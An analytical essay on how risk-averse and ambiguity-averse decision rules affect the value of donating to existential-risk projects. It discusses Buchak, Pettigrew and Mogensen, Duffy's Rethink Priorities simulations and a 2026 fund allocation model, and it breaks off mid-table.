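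A donor can also reduce ambiguity by spreading her money. Buchak imagines a donor dividing $200 between two charities, A and B, where each $100 does either one or two units of good. The chance that A does two units per $100 is either 25% or 75%. B's chance is 75% if A's is 25%, and 25% if A's is 75%. Giving everything to A has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5 units, depending on which estimate is right. Splitting the money equally has an expected value of 3 units either way, so an ambiguity-averse donor prefers to split. Two research programmes that rest on rival theories of the same danger might fit this example.

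### Looking at the whole world

A donor with state-of-the-world risk aversion does not ask what she achieved. She applies REU, Buchak's original rule, to everything that might happen. Suppose the only possibilities are extinction, with a value of zero and a probability of e, and survival, with a value of V. Then

REU = r(1 − e) × V.

A project that cuts the probability of extinction by a small amount d raises this by approximately

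r′(1 − e) × d × V,

where r′(1 − e) is the slope of the risk function at the probability of survival. For a risk-neutral donor the slope is 1, and we get the ordinary expected value. Other donors get a different number, but the slope of an increasing function is not negative. Risk aversion can change the size of the project's value without changing its sign.

The value of d already includes possible backfires. The speculative project has a 1 in a million chance of averting extinction and a 0.13 in a million chance of causing it, so it lowers the overall probability of extinction by 0.87 in a million. A donor who fears the end of the world, whoever causes it, can subtract one probability from the other because she has no reason to treat an extinction she causes as worse than one she fails to prevent.

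With the power function, the slope is a(1 − e)^(a − 1). If the probability of extinction is 10%, a donor who squares her probabilities (a = 2) multiplies the project's value by 1.8, so the speculative project is worth about 15,700 lives to her instead of 8,700. If extinction is 90% likely, she multiplies by only 0.2, because survival is now an unlikely good outcome and risk-averse people give such outcomes less weight. Her risk aversion raises the project's value when extinction is less likely than not and lowers it when extinction is more likely, but the project is always better than doing nothing.

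The same is true when there are many possible futures, as long as extinction is the worst of them. Moving probability from extinction to better futures raises the chance of an outcome at least as good as each of the others. The risk function never decreases, so none of the terms in Buchak's formula can fall.

Buchak compares three kinds of charity in a world worth 0, except for a small chance of a disaster worth −100 and a small chance of a triumph worth +100. A steady increase programme, such as handing out malaria nets, adds just over one unit in the ordinary case. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a plan to settle Mars, raises the chance of the triumph by one percentage point. All three have the same expected value.

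A risk-averse person ranks the insurance first, the steady programme second and the lottery ticket last. A risk-seeking person ranks them the other way round. Neither puts the steady programme first, which Buchak found surprising. So a donor can't justify preferring malaria nets to preventing nuclear war by saying she is cautious about how the world turns out, unless she also thinks the nets do more good on average. The exception is someone so cautious that she cares only about the worst case. She may prefer a programme that improves every outcome slightly, because the insurance makes the disaster less likely but no less bad if it happens.

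### When nobody knows whether the risk goes down

Ambiguity aversion can lead someone to prefer the steady programme. In Buchak's example, the insurance cuts the chance of disaster by somewhat more or less than one percentage point, and nobody knows which. An ambiguity-averse person values the insurance less because of this uncertainty. Risk aversion still favours the insurance, so the choice of someone averse to both risk and ambiguity depends on which aversion is stronger.

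In Buchak's version, the insurance at worst has no effect, so it never ranks below doing nothing. It can rank below doing nothing if the estimates are further apart. Suppose the optimistic estimate is that the programme cuts the chance of disaster by three points, and the pessimistic one is that it raises the chance by one. A donor who gives the pessimistic estimate 75% of the weight is indifferent between the programme and doing nothing. If she gives it any more weight, she rates the programme as worse than doing nothing.

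If the donor knows how likely extinction is, her risk aversion does not affect this reversal. The slope r′(1 − e) multiplies both the optimistic and pessimistic estimates, so it cancels when we compare them. The thresholds are therefore the same as those we found for EDM.

But nobody knows how likely extinction is, and this uncertainty can make the project better than doing nothing. Suppose that estimates of the danger are spread evenly between 1% and 20%, and that the speculative project is equally likely to backfire at each of them. A donor who is ambiguity-averse about the fate of the world puts extra weight on the estimates near 20%. The project moves each estimate by about 0.005 percentage points at most, too little to change which estimates count as pessimistic. So at every level of danger, its good and bad effects get almost their ordinary weights, and its value stays positive. This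 fits the view of Greaves and colleagues that such a project need not make the fate of the world more ambiguous.

A donor who considers only the best and worst estimates could still reject the project, because her worst estimate would now be a 20% danger made slightly worse by a backfire. The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when the project backfires. If the project helps when the danger is great and backfires only when the danger is small, it insures against the pessimistic estimate, so ambiguity aversion counts in its favour. If it backfires mainly when the danger is great, ambiguity aversion counts against it more heavily. We can't tell which is the case from an average chance of backfire.

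### Futures worse than extinction

The arguments so far assume that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, drops this assumption. He challenges longtermism, the view that our most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. He accepts that outcomes should be judged by how much good they contain, as longtermists usually do. But he argues that this determines only the ends of moral action, and that a person choosing the means may use REU instead of expected value.

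His model has four possible futures. In the best and worst, ten billion people are alive at any one time for a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁹ years of human life. He measures value in years lived in extraordinary happiness, and assumes that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good.

| Future | Value | Probability if we do nothing | Weight at an exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
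| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long miserable future might be one in which a small oligarchy enslaves almost everyone. Pettigrew assumes it is a hundred times less likely than the long happy one, in line with longtermists' belief that human welfare will probably keep growing.

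A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three futures become more or less likely in proportion to their existing probabilities. The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value. It adds about a billion years of extraordinary happiness in expectation, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

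Pettigrew then applies an exponent of 1.5, which he considers only moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher this risk-averse would choose seeing four new species for certain over a 10% chance of seeing a hundred. Someone equally risk-averse about saving lives would need a 4.6% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving ten for certain. With this exponent the ranking reverses, putting the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

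The weights in the table explain why. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only about a fifth of the weight. As with DMREU, most of the change comes from shrinking the weight on a small chance of something wonderful, while the weight on the chance of something terrible rises by half. The Happy Future Fund always lowers the probability of extinction, so it never backfires in the usual sense. It is net negative for this donor because preventing extinction makes both long futures slightly more likely, and the added misery outweighs the added happiness.

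The ranking switches when the exponent a is about 1.41, so donors less averse to risk than that would still choose the Happy Future Fund. The two long futures gain probability in the same proportion, so their effects on the rating cancel when the happy future's probability, raised to the power a, equals the miserable future's probability. Those probabilities are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, so the effects cancel when a is 1.4. The small gains from the mediocre future raise the threshold slightly.

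### How far Pettigrew's result depends on his numbers

Pettigrew's ranking of the two charities stays the same for any probability of extinction at exponents of 1.5 and above, and when the donation has a larger or smaller effect. He also considers whether a flourishing humanity has value beyond its pleasures, for example in its art and science. At an exponent of 1.5, this extra value would put the Happy Future Fund ahead if it made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At 1.6, even a factor of 8 would not be enough.

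The result is less robust if the Happy Future Fund also spends part of its money on making good futures more likely relative to the miserable one. Pettigrew lets the Quiet End Foundation do the same, but at an exponent of 1.5, even a modest improvement of this kind puts the Happy Future Fund ahead. At an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead even if the odds of the happy future relative to the miserable one increase eighteenfold.

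The result depends most on the probability of the miserable future. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, the Happy Future Fund beats doing nothing at an exponent of 1.5 if the miserable future is less likely than about 1 in 24 million. At an exponent of 2, the cut-off is about 1 in 100 million. Further risk aversion barely lowers the cut-off, because preventing extinction also makes the mediocre future more likely, and that future is so probable that even a very cautious donor gives it nearly full weight. So someone who thinks the miserable future is twenty times less likely than Pettigrew assumes can reject his conclusion at any plausible level of risk aversion. It is hard to see what evidence could show whether the probability of such an event is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 200 million.

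Some people would instead reject the model because they think humanity's existence is good in itself, even in misery. Pettigrew replies that we value human beings for what they can do and become, and that in the miserable future they never realize that potential. He gives a similar reply to the suggestion that most people want humanity to continue, or that we owe its continuation to our ancestors. He says that people want, and their ancestors wanted, humanity to continue in a way that is good on the whole.

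Pettigrew does not recommend the Quiet End Foundation. He expects many readers to take his result as a reason to reject longtermists' account of value, or their view that only consequences matter, and says he is agnostic about which conclusion to draw. The argument also depends on the decision rule, so anyone who finds its conclusion absurd has to reject REU, reject the longtermist's values or dispute the probabilities.

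### Whose attitude to risk should count

The argument so far applies to donors who are themselves risk-averse. A risk-neutral donor could ignore it, unless she ought to use someone else's attitude to risk when her choice affects other people. Buchak considers three attitudes donors might use: their own, that of the people they are trying to help, or an objectively correct one.

Pettigrew thinks other people's attitudes to risk matter, and gives the example of eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, and if she falls, everyone falls. All eight agree on the odds and on how much the summit is worth, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could seriously harm others, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

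This is a milder version of a principle of Buchak's, which tells us to assume that a person is as risk-averse as is reasonable unless we know otherwise. Pettigrew objects that even a one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance is that cautious would then determine what we should choose for them. He also limits his own principle to choices that risk harm. We may gamble on a companion's behalf if a holiday will be either good or wonderful. But most people are risk-averse, future people probably will be too, and a miserable future would harm them. He therefore thinks it plausible that even a risk-neutral donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

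Pettigrew's second argument depends on how we combine people's attitudes to risk. As an illustration, he suggests a weighted average of their risk functions, with more weight on the cautious. But a risk-neutral person's function does not shrink tiny probabilities, so even a small share of the average keeps the happy future's weight relatively high. If everyone else squares their probabilities, the average in Pettigrew's model favours the Happy Future Fund once risk-neutral people have about 1.8% of the weight. The argument therefore needs either a different way of combining attitudes or a population with almost no risk-neutral people.

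Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then applies a collective risk function to the totals. Mogensen questions whether respect for other people's attitudes supports this procedure. We could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then add up the results.

The two methods can disagree, as Mogensen shows with two people who both square their probabilities. They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or they can flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is 10 without the flip and 11 with it, however the coin lands, so Pettigrew's method favours flipping. But for each person, the flip is worth only a quarter of 11, or 2.75, so both would rather have the certain 5.

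Pettigrew anticipates this kind of case. He replies that any plausible theory concerned with total welfare will sometimes override a unanimous preference, because one option may produce a higher total whatever happens. Mogensen does not dispute this, but objects that we can't override what both people want and claim to do so out of respect for their attitudes to risk. Respecting those attitudes seems to require the person-by-person method, which can rank an option higher even when it is certain to produce less total welfare. Longtermists of the kind Pettigrew addresses cannot accept that, because they care only about how good the outcome is.

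In a later reply, Pettigrew argued that we have to justify only our choice of risk function to other people, and that the theory of value and the evidence settle the rest of the decision. Mogensen answers with a case in which two people both prefer one of two options, even though the total is the same under both, whatever happens. Every risk function therefore rates the options equally. Someone who picked the option neither person preferred could not defend her choice by pointing to her risk function, since every other risk function would have allowed the same choice.

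The person-by-person method has a deeper problem when extinction is at stake, because our choices affect who will exist. To work out how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome. If she is never born in some of them, she has no welfare there, so we can't do the calculation. Counting only people who will exist whatever we do would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. We could instead give people zero welfare in outcomes where they never exist, but Mogensen finds the claim that a nonexistent person has a level of welfare as incredible as the claim that logic has a temperature.

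He also considers a compromise. For each possible population, we use the risk function to work out how good the gamble is for its members if that population exists, and add up the results. We then apply the risk function again across the different populations. In his test case, two gambles are identical except that one of them adds an extra person with a life worth living in one outcome. The compromise rates that gamble at 4.56 and the other at 6.67. The rating drops because the extra person gives two outcomes the same population, so the rule groups them and applies the risk function both within the group and across populations. Nobody is worse off in the gamble with the extra person, so it would be odd to call its lower rating a form of respect for anyone.

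Mogensen knows of no method that avoids these problems and still respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. If he is right, a risk-neutral donor does not have to adopt future generations' risk aversion when deciding whether to fund work to prevent extinction. His objection does not affect Pettigrew's argument to a donor who is risk-averse herself, because that argument does not rely on anyone else's attitudes.

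## Simulations of existential risk projects from 2023

The speculative and cautious projects have fixed chances of success and backfire, but nobody knows these numbers for a real project. In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy (now Laura Muresianu) used ranges instead and simulated several projects under each of the decision rules described above. The existential risk projects with long-lasting effects had by far the highest expected values of all the projects she considered, but they were all worse than doing nothing at a moderate level of difference-making risk aversion.

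### The projects and the unit of value

Duffy compared a risky existential risk project with a conservative one. The risky project is less likely to have any effect, and any effect it has is less certain to be good. But its effects are larger, so its expected value is higher.

She simulated each project twice, once with a benefit lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with a benefit lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years (both 90% confidence intervals). These periods mean different things under different decision rules. Under DMREU and WLU, which count only catastrophes averted or caused, the period ends when some unrelated event would have undone the difference anyway. Under EDM and REU, the period is how long the project keeps affecting the level of risk. She also gave the projects credit for preventing catastrophes short of extinction.

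For comparison, Duffy included malaria nets, a campaign for road safety laws in developing countries, corporate campaigns to get hens out of cages, and two projects for farmed shrimp. One stuns the shrimp before slaughter, and the other, which is hypothetical, would reduce the ammonia in their water.

She measured everything in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For animals, she converted suffering into human equivalents and adjusted for the chance that the animal is not sentient. This puts extinction and the suffering of shrimp on one scale, but DALYs measure only health, so they leave out other benefits of a project, even large ones.

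### What the scores mean

Duffy reported the results on a logarithmic scale because they cover a wide range. A score of 3 means that $1,000 buys 1,000 units of value, and a score of 5 means that it buys 100,000. Negative scores measure harm in the same way, so −3 is a loss of 1,000 units. The table gives her scores as revised in November 2023.

| Decision rule | Long-term risky | Long-term conservative | Near-term risky | Near-term conservative | Hen campaigns | Malaria nets |
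|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DMREU, moderate | −5.3 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| WLU, moderate | −5.4 | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | −5.1 | 4.4 | −3.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| REU, moderate | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
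| REU, moderate, with higher ambiguity aversion | −4.2 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

In expected value, $1,000 given to the long-term risky project does as much good as about $5 million spent on malaria nets. Under moderate DMREU, the same $1,000 does about 200,000 units of harm.

A donor with "moderate" risk aversion here would give up saving ten people for certain only for at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000, which corresponds to a risk exponent of 1.54. Duffy has said that she set this level roughly, using her own intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%.

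The near-term and long-term versions of a project have scores with the same sign under every rule, although the long-term version is worth about sixty times as much in expectation. This follows from the DMREU and EDM formulas, because the value at stake does not affect the sign of either. A horizon of 100,000 years may be far too short for human civilisation, but a longer one would only make the negative scores under these rules more negative.

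### Where the ratings turned negative

Duffy also ran DMREU and WLU at other levels of risk aversion. Even a little risk aversion made the risky projects worse than doing nothing. The conservative projects were still better than doing nothing at low levels, but not at moderate ones. A donor who demanded at least a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people would not fund any of the four projects.

The scores also allow a rough estimate of how much harm the simulated projects did for each unit of good. DMREU multiplies a small chance of harm by about the risk exponent, here 1.54, while the possible benefit can only raise the rating. A rating of −200,000 for the long-term risky project therefore requires an expected harm of at least 130,000 units. Its net expected value is 100,000 units, so its expected good is about 230,000, and its benefit-to-harm ratio, R, is at most about 1.8. The same calculation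 gives a ratio of at most 11 for the long-term conservative project. For the near-term versions, the limits are about 2.2 and 16. (The scores are rounded, so all four could be off by a fifth or so.)

Duffy's projects have a ratio of 1.8, so they do far more harm for each unit of good than the speculative and cautious examples, whose ratios are 7.8 and 90. Under the threshold formula for DMREU, a donor who is more than slightly risk-averse will reject them. If the project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting extinction, she will reject it once she demands more than a 1.4% chance of saving the 1,000. If the chance is one in a million, the threshold is 1.2%, compared with the 1% that a risk-neutral donor requires.

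With a ratio of 11, the thresholds are 3.0% at one in a thousand and 1.9% at one in a million. This fits Duffy's finding that the conservative projects remain net positive under slight risk aversion but are net negative by 3%. The cautious example also becomes net negative at about 3%. Its chance of averting extinction is only one in a million, but its ratio is much better than that of Duffy's conservative project, which offsets the low chance.

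### Checking the formulas against twelve scenarios

Duffy's companion study for Rethink Priorities allows a stricter test, because it uses much the same method but counts only the next 120 to 180 years. It covers twelve hypothetical ways of spending $100 million on existential risk. For each one, Duffy listed the chance of any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of a success, and the size of a backfire relative to a success.

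In scenario 4, for example, a success lowers the probability of extinction by 0.5 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for every $1 billion spent. Backfires are 10% to 60% as large as successes in the scenarios with a 90% chance of having an effect, and 10% to 100% as large in those with a 20% chance. If we treat these ranges as 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, which are skewed towards high values, we get almost exactly the average reductions in risk that Duffy reports. Backfires are then on average 28% as large as successes in the scenarios with a 90% chance of having an effect, and 40% as large in those with a 20% chance.

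That is enough information to apply the DMREU formula. The next table compares the formula's results with Duffy's simulations for eight of the twelve scenarios, assuming a donor who demands a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 (a risk exponent of 1.31). The last three columns are in units of value per $1,000, with the simulated ratings converted from Duffy's logarithmic scores.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Chance of averting extinction | R | Expected value | DMREU, simulated | DMREU, from the formula |
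|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 1 in 170 | 32 | 67,125 | +10,000 | +11,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 1 in 1,300 | 32 | 8,525 | +400 | +560 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 1 in 13,000 | 32 | 844 | −16 | +8 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 1 in 61,000 | 32 | 188 | +2 | −2 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 1 in 22,000 | 4.3 | 422 | −130 | −140 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 1 in 1,300 | 3.0 | 6,320 | −3,200 | −3,100 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 806 | −500 | −460 |
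| 1 | 20% | 55% | 1 in 450,000 | 3.0 | 13 | −8 | −8 |

The formula's ratings are close to the simulated ones in all twelve scenarios. The formula gets the sign wrong only in scenarios 4 and 7, where both ratings are very close to zero compared with the expected value.

Scenarios 10 and 12 have nearly the same chance of averting extinction, but scenario 10 is better than doing nothing and scenario 12 is much worse, because scenario 12 does about ten times as much harm for each unit of good. Scenarios 11, 10, 7 and 4 all have the same ratio of harm to good, and their scores fall towards zero as the chance of averting extinction falls. A donor who demands 3% would therefore need both a low ratio and a fairly high chance of success. Duffy considers scenarios 10, 11 and 12 implausible. Of the nine she considers at least possible, only scenario 4 has a clearly positive score at this level of risk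 aversion, and that score is just 2 units.

Some of the remaining differences are probably noise, because very few simulated futures contain a catastrophe that the project averts or causes. Scenario 2 has the same inputs as scenario 1, except that its successes are twice as large, so its expected value should be double, but the simulated values are 47 and 13. The main study seems to have a similar problem. Rethink Priorities originally gave the long-term conservative project a WLU score of −2, meaning a loss of between 100 and 1,000 units. After the November revision, the loss was about 6,300 units, although the listed corrections concerned only shrimp, malaria and how the table displays scores. We can be fairly confident about the sign of most of these ratings, but less confident about their size.

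### A built-in penalty in WLU

The companion study also shows that c in the WLU formula, which could be read as an exponent or a multiplier, is an exponent. Duffy's results imply that about 1.2 trillion years of life are at stake. If c is an exponent, then at her low setting of c = 0.05, each year of life lost counts about 9 times as much as each year saved. Scenarios with a ratio of 3.0 or 4.3 should then be net negative and those with a ratio of 32 should be positive, which is what she found in all twelve cases. If c were a multiplier, each year lost would count more than a hundred billion times as much, and every scenario would be net negative.

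But the exponent version rejects any project with a ratio below 3, however small c is. The two risky projects in the main study have ratios of about 2, so we can learn little about caution from their negative WLU ratings at "small amounts" of risk aversion. The DMREU results don't have this problem, since DMREU becomes ordinary expected value when its exponent is 1.

The conservative projects have ratios well above 3, so the setting does matter for them. If eight billion people live through each year of the long-term period, about 300 trillion years of life are at stake, and the long-term conservative project becomes net negative at a c of about 0.05, which is below Duffy's moderate setting of 0.10.

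### Credit for lowering the risk

Under EDM, which values a project for changing the probability of extinction, the long-term risky project loses 95% of its expected value at the lower level of ambiguity aversion and is worse than doing nothing at the higher level. The long-term conservative project loses almost none of its expected value at the lower level and a bit more than a third at the higher one. It would still do over a thousand times as much good as malaria nets.

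The twelve scenarios help to explain this. They fall into three groups, and the EDM formula from the previous section gives a threshold for each:

| Scenarios | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | EDM threshold (a) | Chance of saving 1,000 people demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 and 12 | 20% | 55% | 1.4 | 3.4% |
| 3, 5 and 8 | 90% | 55% | 2.3 | 14% |
| 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11 | 90% | 90% | 8.7 | 59% |

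In Duffy's simulations, the scenarios in the top row became net negative at the higher level of ambiguity aversion, and all the others stayed positive at both levels. A high chance of backfire does not by itself make a project worse than doing nothing under EDM. Scenario 8 stayed positive even though it has a 40.5% chance of raising the risk of extinction, compared with 9% for scenario 12, which became net negative. Scenario 8 is also far more likely to do good, and its backfires are milder.

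All three groups include projects that a DMREU donor at the 3% level would reject. For a philanthropist, the case for a project like scenario 7, whose expected value is more than forty times that of malaria nets, depends almost entirely on whether lowering the probability of extinction counts as doing good.

### The state of the world

Duffy's REU model considers eight bad states of the world, which differ in whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Without ambiguity aversion, all four existential risk projects are better than doing nothing, as they should be if extinction is the worst that can happen. The higher level of ambiguity aversion makes the risky projects net negative but not the conservative ones, the same pattern as under EDM.

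The size of the REU scores is harder to explain. In the companion study, Rethink Priorities describes this kind of risk aversion as making existential risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes. That is true compared with DMREU and WLU, but not compared with expected value. Switching from expected value to REU reduces the long-term risky project from 5,000 times as good as malaria nets to 1,000 times as good, and the other three projects lose a similar share of their value.

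In the simple two-outcome model from the previous section, risk aversion raises the value of preventing extinction unless extinction is more likely than not. If "moderate" again means an exponent of 1.54, a fall this large would require a 98% chance of extinction in that model. The same fall appears in the companion study, which covers less than two centuries, so a high assumed risk is an unlikely explanation. The fall may instead come from how the eight states combine.

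Duffy's model also leaves out outcomes worse than losing the future, such as the long miserable future in Pettigrew's argument. She mentions that later versions might include suffering on that scale. The positive REU scores therefore don't show whether a donor who fears a miserable future should fund these projects.

### Hens, shrimp and road safety

In principle, any charity that might do harm can become worse than doing nothing under DMREU or WLU. The hen campaigns were worse than doing nothing at the highest level of WLU that Duffy tested. They did good in the vast majority of her simulations but a great deal of harm in a few, and the rule gave those few enough weight to exceed the good in the rest. At every other level and under every other rule, the campaigns remained better than doing nothing, and they were nearly always more than ten times as good as malaria nets.

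The shrimp and road safety projects lost value but stayed positive at the levels of risk aversion in Duffy's summary table. The shrimp ammonia project depends on shrimp being sentient, to which she gives an average probability of 40%. Moderate risk aversion under DMREU cuts its value from about 1,500 units per $1,000 to about 130. The road safety campaign has a 24% chance of succeeding and about the same expected value as malaria nets, but a low-to-moderate aversion to achieving nothing cuts its value by at least half. Both projects are unlikely to succeed but have little chance of doing harm, so risk aversion makes them poor investments but not worse than doing nothing, as the DMREU formula predicts.

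This contrast partly results from Duffy's assumptions. In the companion study, she assumes that animal welfare and global health projects have small downside risks, and lists this among the assumptions that favour those causes. She also counts only the direct effects of each project. In a comment on the study, Vasco Grilo argued that people saved from malaria will eat farmed animals, and estimated that this reduces the value of the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, by about 9%. He thought the true figure could be higher or lower, and that effects on wild animals might matter more. A donor who is very averse to causing harm would have to consider side effects like these before concluding that malaria nets are safe.

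### Guessed inputs

Many of the inputs are guesses or, as Duffy puts it, based on considered judgment. She works out what follows from a set of assumptions and does not claim to have measured the cost-effectiveness of any real existential risk project. She also says that neither the method nor the results represent her or Rethink Priorities' final view of what such work is worth.

Several assumptions in the companion study favour existential risk work. Every project has positive expected value, backfires are smaller than successes, and $100 million has at least a 20% chance of changing the risk. The risky projects still become net negative when risk aversion is high enough. With less generous assumptions, they would become net negative at even lower levels of risk aversion, or have negative expected value to begin with.

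The main study is more sensitive in the other direction because its ratios are so low. If the long-term risky project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting extinction and the speculative project's ratio of 7.8, its DMREU threshold would be 2.6% instead of 1.4%. With the cautious project's ratio of 90, the threshold would be 5.5%, enough to satisfy Duffy's moderately risk-averse donor. No one has shown that any of these ratios is realistic, so her table is not evidence that existential risk projects in general fail at 3%.

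Duffy also considers only a single donation to one cause, and ignores diminishing returns. Combining independent projects would raise the DMREU threshold. With a ratio of 11, increasing the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the threshold from 2.1% to 3.0%. She suggests studying diversification and repeated giving next.

Philosophers disagree about whether WLU should apply to the difference one makes or to the value of the whole world. Duffy applies it to the difference because estimating the total value of everything else in the world seems intractable. This amounts to assuming that the total is zero. Including everything else could change the weights WLU gives to each outcome, so her WLU results apply only to donors who care about their own contribution.

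### Whether the effects would last

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, the blogger JKM (2023) criticised the series that includes Duffy's study for treating existential risk work as a single generic activity. Such a project may achieve little because humanity might survive one danger only to succumb to another soon afterwards, or because someone else might have done the same work anyway. JKM asked for research on specific projects that avoid both problems, perhaps by influencing events that can happen only once and have permanent results. JKM's examples include which country first develops artificial general intelligence. Arvo Muñoz Morán, who wrote another study in the series, thanked JKM and did not dispute the criticism.

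Muñoz Morán's own study raises a similar doubt about Duffy's time periods. According to JKM's summary, it suggests that a project is unlikely to reduce the risk for more than 50 years. Under EDM and REU, even Duffy's near-term projects reduce it for at least 100 years in most simulations, and her long-term projects for 10,000 or more. If so, her scores for both kinds of project are much too high, although a shorter period would not change the sign of the DMREU and EDM ratings.

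The possibility that someone else would do the same work is a bigger threat. If another funder would have averted the catastrophe, the project gets no credit for that, but its backfires do just as much harm unless the other funder would have made the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the long-term conservative project's successes would have happened anyway, but none of its backfires. Its ratio would fall from 11 to 5.5, and if its chance of success was one in a thousand before the adjustment, its DMREU threshold would fall from 3.0% to about 2.2%. The same adjustment would lower the long-term risky project's ratio to 0.9, so even a risk-neutral donor would prefer to do nothing.

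## A donor model in use since 2026

Calculations like those in the 2023 study, which used hypothetical projects, now direct real donations. On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donors' money and divides it among eight other funds. Three of these work on catastrophic risks: Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity. Two others work on global health and three on animal welfare. Donors can run a version of the model with their own assumptions through an online quiz called the Donor Compass.

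In Rethink Priorities' published worked example, all three catastrophic-risk funds have positive expected value, but for a donor who distrusts the most optimistic simulations, all three are worse than doing nothing. The Cross-Cause Fund still gives money to catastrophic-risk work because it divides its budget among several moral outlooks, some of which are risk-neutral.

### From simulations to a score

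The model starts with many simulations of what each fund's grants might achieve. For the catastrophic-risk funds, each result is measured in years of human life saved or lost. At launch, the model reduced these results to a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything more than 500 years away. Each risk profile converts a spread of possible results into one number.

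To score a fund, the model takes the six numbers for the chosen risk profile and applies this formula to each kind of effect:

score = moral weight × sum of (value in each period × weight on that period).

It then adds up the scores for the different effects, such as lives saved and income gained.

A worldview is a complete set of these choices. It includes moral weights for humans and animals, a weight for each time period, a risk profile, and a discount for the chance that AI will disrupt the work of the other funds. Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews at launch and gave each a credence, a number between 0 and 1 expressing how much confidence that worldview deserves.

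### The risk profiles

Rethink Priorities' user guide describes five kinds of risk profile. The Neutral profile uses ordinary expected value. WLU, which weights results by their size, comes in several strengths. The other three use fixed cut-offs or multipliers.

Downside Critical multiplies every result below zero by 5. A project is therefore net negative under this profile if its benefit-to-harm ratio, R, is below 5. Simulations in which the project has no effect count as zero, so they don't affect the sign.

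Upside Skeptical ranks the results from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight on a result at percentile p is

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5)).

The weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and is zero above the 99.9th. The model then divides by the average weight, which is about 0.98. The model applies no matching discount at the bottom of the ranking, so harms keep their full weight.

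Under this profile, a high chance of no effect can greatly reduce a project's value. The speculative project has no effect 97.3% of the time and does harm 0.81% of the time, so all its successes lie above the 98th percentile, where the weights are small. These weights reduce the project's 1.89% chance of success to an effective 0.05%, but its chance of harm is almost unchanged. The cautious project succeeds 45% of the time, and most of its successes lie below the cut-off.

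The Combined profile discounts the top results and multiplies harms by 5. The table applies these rules to the two example projects, assuming that ten billion lives are at stake and that projects get credit for lowering the probability of extinction.

| Risk profile | Speculative project | Cautious project |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +8,700 | +9,900 |
| Downside Critical | +3,600 | +9,400 |
| Upside Skeptical | −1,000 | +9,600 |
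| Combined | −6,300 | +9,200 |

Upside Skeptical is much harsher if the model counts only catastrophes averted or caused. Both projects have a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, which puts all their benefits above the 99.9th percentile. The profile gives those benefits no weight, so any chance of causing extinction makes a project net negative, however large its R. Duffy's comment on the launch post suggests that the new model does count changes in probability. She explained that a project which lowers the risk now raises the probability that civilisation survives to each later year.

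### How the catastrophic-risk funds score

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores under the Neutral and Upside Skeptical profiles. The donor in its example cares only about humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of their full weight. The data are from 31 March 2026. The last column of the table gives a limit on R derived from the two scores.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside Skeptical | Highest possible R |
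|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ | 23 |
| Nuclear weapons (Longview) | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ | 23 |
| AI safety (Longview) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ | 1.04 |
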